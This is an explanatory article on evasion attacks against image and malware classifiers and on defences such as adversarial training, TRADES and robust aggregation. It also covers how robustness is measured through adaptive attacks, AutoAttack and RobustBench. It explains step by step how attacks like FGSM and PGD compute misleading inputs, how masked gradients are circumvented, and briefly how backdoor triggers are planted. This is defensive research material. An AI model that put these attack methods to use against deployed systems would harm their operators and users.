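# Adversarial Training and Robust Aggregation as Defences Against Evasion Attacks, and What They Cost

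## What is an evasion attack, and where can a defender intervene?

An evasion attack changes an input to a machine-learning model in use so that the model gives a wrong output. The attacker does not alter the model. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through, or someone might put stickers on a road sign so that a car's vision system misreads it. Researchers described such attacks on spam filters in 2004, and work on them grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently showed how to compute input changes that cause neural networks to make errors.

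The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which a model trains on inputs altered to maximise its current loss. Discussions of machine-learning security often mention other techniques too. Input validation checks, transforms or rejects inputs before the model acts on them. Robust aggregation combines contributions from many participants by a rule that limits the influence of a corrupted minority. Gradient compression saves bandwidth by shortening the messages that participants send during training. Neither robust aggregation nor gradient compression was designed to counter evasion, and whether either helps depends on how the attack works and the point at which the technique acts.

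### The gradient that an attacker uses

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a picture, and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. Usually it computes a probability for every label and picks the label with the highest one. Training also uses a loss, J(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a classifier with parameters θ did on an input x with true label y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.1 gives about 2.3.

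A gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each of a set of numbers. In training, those numbers are the parameters θ, and the training software moves them slightly against the gradient to lower the loss. An attacker instead holds θ fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input x. This gradient has one entry per pixel, and each entry's sign gives the direction to move that pixel to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone who can train a neural network already has the tools to attack one.

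In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f assign a chosen wrong label to x + r, and for every network they studied they found changes that people could hardly see. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none.

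Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple reason, which a linear classifier makes plain. Such a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 inputs. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that the attacker may move each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. The worst change moves every input by the full amount in the direction that lowers the score:

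3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A score above zero means the correct class, and the attack lowers the picture's score from 0.5 to about −0.46. Slightly more than half the permitted change would have been enough to bring the score below zero. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only 0.017. Thousands of changes too small to notice have a large combined effect when they all move the score in the same direction, and this effect grows with the number of inputs.

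Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the input, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the most that any one input value may change. The best-known demonstration of the method used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, against GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recounts that the network labelled the altered picture of a panda a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. On handwritten digits, with ε raised to 0.25, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs. Stronger attacks such as PGD (projected gradient descent) repeat the step many times.

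The extent of the damage from one linear step is decent but inconclusive evidence for the linear explanation. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) mention another possibility in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is that models may rely on image features that do not match human perception.

### Malware and fraud

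The other group of 2013 started from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a later posting of their 2013 work, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors that judge a PDF file by counting the keywords in its internal structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the researchers allowed only additions and measured the budget in added keywords. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files. Adding five to ten keywords then got a malicious file past a linear detector almost every time. The attack uses the same linear calculation as before. It raises the count of the keyword whose weight helps the attacker most, up to its limit, then goes on to the next.

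A failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. Neural networks seemed much safer at first because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. When the researchers added a term that pulled each malicious file towards the keyword profile of legitimate files, the attack succeeded far more often. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments with the first demonstration that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable too.

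The PDF case also shows that an evasion attack need not be invisible. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example by its very small distance from the original, as is usual for images. But nobody inspects a PDF's keyword counts by eye, so the malware author's constraint is instead that the exploit must still run.

Criminals outside the laboratory often evade models without using optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. They also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers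 had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. Most of the research on defences measures resistance to small, computed changes, which are only part of the problem.

### Stating the threat

A claim that a model resists evasion means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between gray-box, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on only 100 files, labelled by querying the real one, and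 attacks computed on the substitute worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge. Adversarial examples also transfer between models to some extent. In one of the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, images altered so that one network misclassified all of them caused an error rate of 20.3% on a second network with smaller layers, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. According to the NIST taxonomy, recent query-based attacks on image classifiers and similar systems typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

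Researchers usually limit the change to an image, η, by capping its norm, a measure of its size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of η, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Much research on small colour images uses an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

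Whether a model withstands an attack can depend on the norm used to limit the attacker. The earlier linear classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.01. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 could overturn a score of 0.5. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can shift the score by at most 0.5 times the L2 length of the weights, or about 0.28, which is too little to change the classification. Each budget also allows changes that the other forbids. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.7, which exceeds the L2 budget. Raising a single colour value by 0.5 just fits the L2 budget but is about 16 times the L∞ limit. Any figure for robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore needs to be reported with its norm and budget.

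### Poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack targets a detector that has already been trained, whereas data poisoning interferes with the training itself. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse the two because both involve tampering with data. A malware author who adds keywords to a finished file doesn't change the detector's parameters. In a poisoning attack, the malware author tampers with the training data or the training updates, for instance by planting malicious files labelled "clean", so that the detector learns the wrong rule.

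A backdoor is a kind of poisoning in which the attacker trains a hidden response into the model. The model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. Using the trigger looks much like evasion, since the attacker alters an input to get a wrong answer. But a backdoor attacker needs access to the training as well as the input, because the attack relies on a weakness the attacker installed rather than one that ordinary training left behind.

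### One round of federated learning

Much of the work on robust aggregation and gradient compression concerns federated learning, in which clients such as phones or hospitals keep their data and send only model updates to a server. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard procedure. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to a random fraction of the clients. Each of these clients makes several passes of gradient descent over its own data and returns the updated parameters. The server averages them, weighting each client by its number of training examples, and starts the next round from that average.

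Suppose two clients take part, one with 300 examples and one with 100. For one parameter, the larger client sends 0.2 and the smaller sends 0.6. The average, weighted by number of examples, is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. Plain averaging offers no protection against a Byzantine client, a participant that may send anything through fault or malice. If the smaller client sends 19.4 instead of 0.6, the average becomes 5.

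The first step of the round matters most for evasion, because the server must send clients the parameters so that they can train the model, which gives every participating client a white-box copy. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) concludes that federated learning increases the need for defences against white-box evasion. In a network of hundreds of millions of phones, an attacker may be chosen only once, if ever, and the parameters will have changed by the time the model is deployed. An old copy is probably still useful, though, since adversarial examples often transfer between related models. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) examines the case in which one client uses its own model to craft inputs that fool other clients' models.

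The updates that clients send to the server can also be used to reconstruct private data. McMahan and colleagues give a simple example in which a text model represents a message by the words it contains. The non-zero entries of the gradient can then reveal exactly which words a user typed. This attack damages privacy and need not cause any wrong output. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which the client sends, whereas an evasion attacker needs the gradient with respect to the input and can compute it locally from the copy of the model.

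### Four places to intervene

| Defence | Where it acts | Original threat or problem | Bearing on evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Training inputs | Evasion | Direct |
| Robust aggregation | Client updates or predictions, as a server combines them | Byzantine clients and poisoning | Indirect |
| Gradient compression | Messages from clients to the server | Cost of communication | Indirect |
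| Input validation | Incoming inputs, before the model acts on them | Malformed or hostile inputs, including evasion | Direct |

Defences aimed directly at evasion attacks can still fail. The NIST taxonomy counts adversarial training among the few approaches that have held up against strong attacks, but it also reports that two researchers bypassed ten input-validation methods for detecting adversarial examples.

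Robust aggregation can help against evasion indirectly, by protecting training. It replaces the plain average of client updates with a rule such as the median, so that a few corrupted updates cannot move the model far. This alone does not stop evasion, because a single FGSM step can still defeat a model trained entirely on honest updates. An attacker who controls some clients could also use bad updates to spoil adversarial training, then exploit the weakened model with altered inputs. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests combining robust aggregation with adversarial training against such an attacker, though in 2019 it described this line of work as speculative and largely unexplored.

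Gradient compression is a weaker candidate for a defence. It is meant to cope with slow uploads, which McMahan and colleagues expected to run at 1 MB per second or less. Shortening the message to the server hides nothing from an attacker who already has the model's parameters, so compression can affect evasion only by changing the model that training produces.

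## How does adversarial training work?

Ordinary training searches for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst allowed version of each input in place of the input itself:

min_θ E[ max_{‖η‖ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + η, y) ]

Here E is the average over inputs x with labels y, and J, η and ε are again the loss, the attacker's change and the budget. The inner step is an evasion attack, which looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed input. Problems of this min-max form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

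The objective covers every change within the budget, not just those made by known attacks. If the worst-case loss on an input stays below about 0.69, the correct label keeps more than half of the probability, so no allowed change can make the model misclassify the input. Nobody can compute this worst-case loss exactly for a large neural network, so in practice training uses a strong attack to approximate it.

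### The training loop

That attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x_t, y)) )

The projection Π returns the input to the nearest point within the budget. With an L∞ budget, it simply cuts any pixel's change back to ε if the change has grown larger. As in FGSM, taking the sign moves every pixel equally far, however small its gradient. (The attack climbs the loss despite its name, which refers to descending the negative of the loss.)

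The full training procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Add a random change within the budget to each input.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each altered input, and move every input value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project each input back into the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the altered inputs, and move the parameters a little against it.
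7. Discard the altered inputs and go on to the next batch.

The parameters change after every batch, so the software has to attack each example again each time it reappears. Each attack also starts from a new random point, which is why Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within a batch.

They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures in ten classes. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. Seven steps add up to 14, enough to reach the edge of the budget from most random starts. With ordinary training, their larger network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly but only 3.5% after a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training changed these figures to 87.3% and 45.8%. The number of steps matters, since the same network trained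 on single FGSM steps scored 0% against PGD.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD approximates the worst case well enough by running it from 100,000 random starts around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many altered pictures that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much worse inputs than PGD does. This is reasonable evidence about gradient attacks, but all the runs could have missed a rare, much worse input.

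### PGD by hand

For example, a linear model with weights (2, −1) computes the score 2x₁ − x₂. A positive score means label +1, which is the correct label for the input (0.5, 0.2). The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.1, and for simplicity starts from the unaltered input. Lowering the score raises the loss, so each step lowers x₁ and raises x₂.

| Step | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
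| Start | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 |
| 4, before projection | (0.1, 0.6) | −0.4 |
| 4, after projection | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 |

The third step changes the label. The fourth step would move both inputs 0.4 away from their original values, so the projection undoes it. Starting from a random point doesn't change the result here. From (0.7, 0.1), for example, the attack reaches the same point after five steps.

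A linear model does not really need PGD, because the worst change simply moves every input by the full budget, as in the earlier example with 3,072 inputs. Call the score multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1) the margin, which is positive when the model is right. Then

worst-case margin = clean margin − ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

In the example, this is 0.8 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.1, the value PGD found. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) includes the same kind of term in its loss for linear classifiers, where how the weights are measured depends on the norm of the budget.

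Training on the worst-case margin therefore penalises large weights. Ordinary training can lower the loss on an input the model already classifies correctly by scaling up all the weights. Under attack, scaling up the weights lowers the loss only if the worst-case margin is already positive. Doubling the weights in the example would raise the clean margin from 0.8 to 1.6, but would also lower the worst-case margin from −0.1 to −0.2.

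The formula also gives a rough rule for which weights are worth having. Each unit of weight on an input raises the margin by the input's average agreement with the label and lowers it by ε, so the weight helps only if that agreement is greater than ε. If ε is 0.3, for example, weight on an input with average agreement of 0.5 still helps, but weight on an input with agreement of 0.1 reduces the margin overall.

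### Why the weight update works, and where the argument is shaky

The weight update in step 6 treats the altered inputs as fixed, although they depend on the parameters. If θ changes, so does the worst input, and it might seem that the gradient should account for this. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s, in work on allocating weapons, shows when it need not. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one example. If exactly one change η* produces it, then

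∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ J(θ, x + η*, y)

The altered input already has the highest loss the budget allows, so the small shift in that input when the model's weights change does not affect how fast the worst-case loss changes.

The linear example confirms this. Differentiating the formula for the worst-case margin with respect to the weights gives (0.5 − 0.3, 0.2 + 0.3) = (0.2, 0.5). Differentiating the score at the worst input, with that input held fixed, gives the same result. Adding half of this gradient to the weights changes them from (2, −1) to (2.1, −0.75) and raises the worst-case margin from −0.1 to 0.045. The model now withstands the attack, and the sum of the absolute values of its weights is smaller.

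Neural networks meet the theorem's conditions only approximately. The theorem requires a loss whose gradient varies continuously with the parameters, but many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because training will practically never land exactly on a kink. They also acknowledged that PGD finds only local maxima, but argued that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point, so the update at least lowers the loss on the altered input that PGD found. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the inner solution is inexact.

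A more troublesome condition is that there be only one worst input. Mądry and colleagues claimed that when several tie, the gradient at any one of them, if it is not zero, still shows how to lower the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). As a simple illustration, suppose a model has parameters a and b, and two altered versions of an input tie for worst, with losses 1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − 2b. At a = b = 0, both losses are 1. The gradient for the first version is (1, 2), and a step of 0.1 against it moves the parameters to (−0.1, −0.2). The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, so the worst-case loss rises. A smaller step would still raise it, but by less.

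Near-ties cause the same trouble if the training step is large enough, and they seem to be common. Cevher reports in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* that attacks from different starting points end at clearly different inputs with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had found the same pattern and taken it as a good sign, because it suggested that PGD was coming close to the worst loss, but it also makes it less plausible that there is a single worst input.

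Latorre and colleagues proposed an alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction, which uses several adversarial examples at once and searches for the best combination of their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) later adapted the method to text. In the example above, the average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step of 0.1 against it lowers both losses to 0.9. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method made robustness rise faster early in training in networks with smooth units and without batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and the researchers could not explain why.

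One possible reason is that successive errors partly cancel. In the example, the second version's loss has just risen, so the next attack would find that version, and a step against its gradient would lower both losses to 0.8. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily over training, so the justification for the weight update is now mainly empirical.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that training can fail to converge even when the attacker and model each make an exact best response to the other in turn, and even when the model is linear. For example, an input might have an average agreement with the label of 0.1, with an attack budget of 0.3. If the model gives this input a positive weight, the attacker shifts the agreement to −0.2. A model refitted completely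 to the altered data would then choose a negative weight, the attacker would shift the agreement to 0.4, and the weight would turn positive again. The robust choice is a weight of zero. Small weight updates should make the swings smaller, which is a reason not to refit the model completely after each attack.

An attacker wants the model to output a wrong label, but PGD usually maximises the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. With more than two classes, the change that maximises this loss may not cause an error even when another allowed change would. Suppose one allowed change gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.35 and 0.25, while another gives the correct label 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50. The first has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), so PGD would select it, but only the second causes an error. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial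 Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this mismatch undermines the standard method. Their attack instead runs a separate search for each wrong label, or nine per example with ten classes, and maximises that label's score minus the correct label's score. The weight update keeps the usual loss.

### TRADES: separating mistakes from fragility

The min-max objective combines two problems, since a model can fail under attack because it was wrong already or because a correct answer was fragile. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split them apart:

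robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, ordinary training gave a natural error of 4.8% and a boundary error of at least 91.7%. Adversarial training raised the natural error to 12.7% and cut the measured boundary error to 41.5%. (These boundary errors are minimums because a stronger attack might break more answers.)

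The training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this split, called TRADES, has a term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the model's output for the unaltered input and f(x′) is its output for the altered one. The first term is the ordinary loss, which compares the output with the correct label. The second term compares the two outputs, and so penalises any change of answer under attack. Because the second term doesn't involve the correct label, it can also be computed on unlabelled data.

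The TRADES attack is PGD with a different objective, which is to find the x′ whose output differs most from f(x). It can't start at x, where the difference is smallest and the gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues add a tiny amount of random noise before the first step.

The weight β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, sets how much stability counts relative to ordinary accuracy. In an artificial example from the paper, inputs lie on a line and the label alternates between neighbouring stretches of length ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can change every answer. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, and no attack can raise its error rate. TRADES tends towards the perfect classifier when β is near zero and towards the constant one when β is very large.

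Real data are less extreme. Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, on the usual L∞ budget of about 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly changed over the same range. Researchers disagree about how far such losses are unavoidable.

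TRADES also achieved higher robust accuracy than the original method, though its clean accuracy was lower. On a larger network with β set to 6, it reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues under a similar 20-step attack.

### What the model learns differently

The linear example suggested that adversarial training discards inputs that agree with the label only weakly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) extended this idea to neural networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks. If the label y is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to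 each input. Useful but non-robust features predict the label on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can make them indicate the wrong label.

Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, because both lower the loss. On this account, an adversarial example may exploit a pattern that people can't see but that really does predict the label in the data. Models trained separately on similar data would pick up similar patterns, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. Adversarial training raises the loss when a model relies on such patterns.

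Ilyas and colleagues supported the account with two experiments. In one, they used a robust model to build a new training set. For each original training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the robust model's last internal layer responded to both in much the same way. This was meant to keep the features the robust model used and make the rest useless. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was substantially robust. When they built the set from an ordinary model instead, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

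In the other experiment, the researchers altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. A person looking at this training set would see, for instance, a dog labelled "cat". Yet when the new classes were random, networks trained on these pictures reached 63.3% accuracy on normal, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. When each class was always changed to one particular other class, accuracy was still 43.7%, even though the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The networks must have learned something useful from changes that people could hardly see.

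A follow-up study found that a little robust information had leaked into the randomly relabelled pictures, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy. Another researcher built adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features, so these features can't be the only cause of vulnerability.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a serious objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They pointed out that a feature's usefulness for one kind of training proves little, since even a meaningless backdoor trigger predicts its label. So they trained models without labels on pictures built to contain only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a simple classifier to what the models had learned. One method was diffusion, in which a model learns to remove noise from pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set with 200 classes, diffusion models trained on robust features kept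 86% of the accuracy achieved by training on the original pictures. Those trained on non-robust features kept 14%, compared with 65% under ordinary labelled training. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular kind of training.

This result weakens the claim that non-robust features carry general information about the pictures. It weakens the explanation of why classifiers are vulnerable less, because a classifier can come to depend on a shortcut that works only for labelled training. Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with the original account. When they tested the supposedly robust training sets with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, models trained on them without labels showed hardly any robustness, and even the ordinary classifiers showed only limited robustness. If this holds, removing fragile features from the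 data can't replace attacking the model during training.

Mądry and colleagues inspected their small MNIST network to see how adversarial training had changed it. The first layer had 32 filters but used only three, each of which set pixels below some threshold to zero, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect on the rest of the network. When they built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test picture.

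## How is robustness measured, and when is the number wrong?

Computing robust accuracy exactly requires accounting for every change within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that this is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently. Researchers instead run attacks and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly.

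Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true figure. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that input, but a stronger attack might break some of the inputs that survived. If a model classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack breaks 40 of those 90, its true robust accuracy on the 100 pictures is at most 50%.

Running more attacks can only lower this upper bound on robust accuracy, as long as a picture counts as robust only when every attack on it fails. Averaging the results across attacks is a mistake. If one attack succeeds on half the pictures and a second succeeds on the other half, the average robust accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who uses both succeeds on every picture. According to Croce and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting averages over attacks.

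A certificate proves that no change within the budget can alter a particular prediction, so the share of inputs with correct, certified predictions is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If 30 of the 100 pictures have such predictions, the true figure lies between 30% and 50%.

One simple way to get a certificate is to track the range of values that each part of a network can take. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack can succeed. These ranges are often too wide. For example, suppose that an input x can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, two internal units u and v both copy it, and the margin is u − v + 0.1. The margin is always 0.1, so the prediction is safe. But a method that treats u and v as independent finds a margin anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3, and can't certify it. (Randomised smoothing, which averages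 predictions over noisy copies of an input, gives a different kind of certificate.)

The two bounds can nearly meet if training keeps these ranges tight. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a small network for CIFAR-10 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. For networks without such training, Croce and colleagues warn that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness. Most published comparisons therefore use the upper bound, so their accuracy depends on how strong the attacks are.

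### How a defence can hide the gradient

Gradient masking makes this upper bound much too high. The damaging inputs still exist, but the gradient no longer leads an attacker to them. Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, is the classic case. It changes the step that turns a network's scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. In defensive distillation, a first network trains at a high temperature, such as 100. A second network then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The defender deploys the second network with T set back to 1. Learning from probabilities instead of hard labels was meant to make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

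With two classes and a temperature of 100, the network needs a score difference of 500 to give the correct class a probability of 99.3%. At a temperature of 1, the same scores give the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is proportional to this probability, so it also becomes zero, and FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow.

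The network is no safer, though, because the class with the highest score is the same at every temperature. An attacker can restore the gradient by dividing the scores by 100 before computing the loss. Carlini and David Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2016 with attacks that used the scores instead of the probabilities.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed to take account of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes two general tools for building one. Some defences round the input, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real model forwards but replaces the rounding with a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient. Other defences add randomness, so the gradient changes from run to run. Expectation over Transformation averages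 the gradient over many random draws.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on masking, and the attacks did not refute its claims.

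Researchers who proposed defences then began to include their own adaptive attacks, but this didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, although each had come with an attempt at an adaptive evaluation. This is strong evidence that a defender's own failure to break a defence means little, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, because they picked which defences to study.

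Adversarially trained networks have lost much less accuracy under stronger attacks than some other defences. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under attack in their original test and has 44.04% on RobustBench. The larger TRADES network fell from 56.6% to 53.08%. Four other defences on the same leaderboard score between 0% and 1.35%, two of which appeared at major conferences.

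The likely reason is that a model can't easily lower its loss in PGD training by masking its gradients instead of becoming more robust, because the attack takes several steps from a random start. Training on single FGSM steps does allow masking, which is why the network that Mądry and colleagues trained that way scored 0% against PGD.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time, and two experts may get different results. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without tuning. Each attack runs only on the inputs that survived the ones before it:

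1. **PGD on the usual loss.** This version adjusts its own step size, since a badly chosen step size can make a model look more robust than it is.
2. **PGD on the difference of logits ratio.** This loss compares the correct class's score with the best wrong one, then divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the others 3 and 1, the ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at 0.5, so the large scores of defensive distillation can't hide it.
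3. **Targeted FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, and succeeds if that change fits the budget.
4. **Square Attack.** This black-box attack searches at random and uses no gradients at all.

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack is not adaptive, they exclude the kinds of model most likely to defeat it. A model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, must give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimisation procedure to classify. Each entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, though the organisers may list a model temporarily as "unverified" without one. They acknowledge that these restrictions could bias the leaderboard, but consider this better than listing greatly inflated scores.

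Models that meet the rules still need a safeguard. If Square Attack succeeds where gradient attacks failed, even though gradient attacks use more information about the model, something is probably wrong with the gradients. AutoAttack therefore warns when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and RobustBench marks the result as potentially unreliable.

A defence called k-winners-take-all prompted this rule. It keeps only the largest few values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values survive, so the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of how the network behaves nearby. The defence's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack cut this to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut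 the accuracy to 7.4%. RobustBench also cites an adaptive attack that left another network with the same defence at 0.16%.

### The best current scores

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% against L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The model, a large adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16, comes from a 2024 study of scaling laws. It misclassifies about 6% of test images without any attack, and an attacker can raise that to at least 26%.

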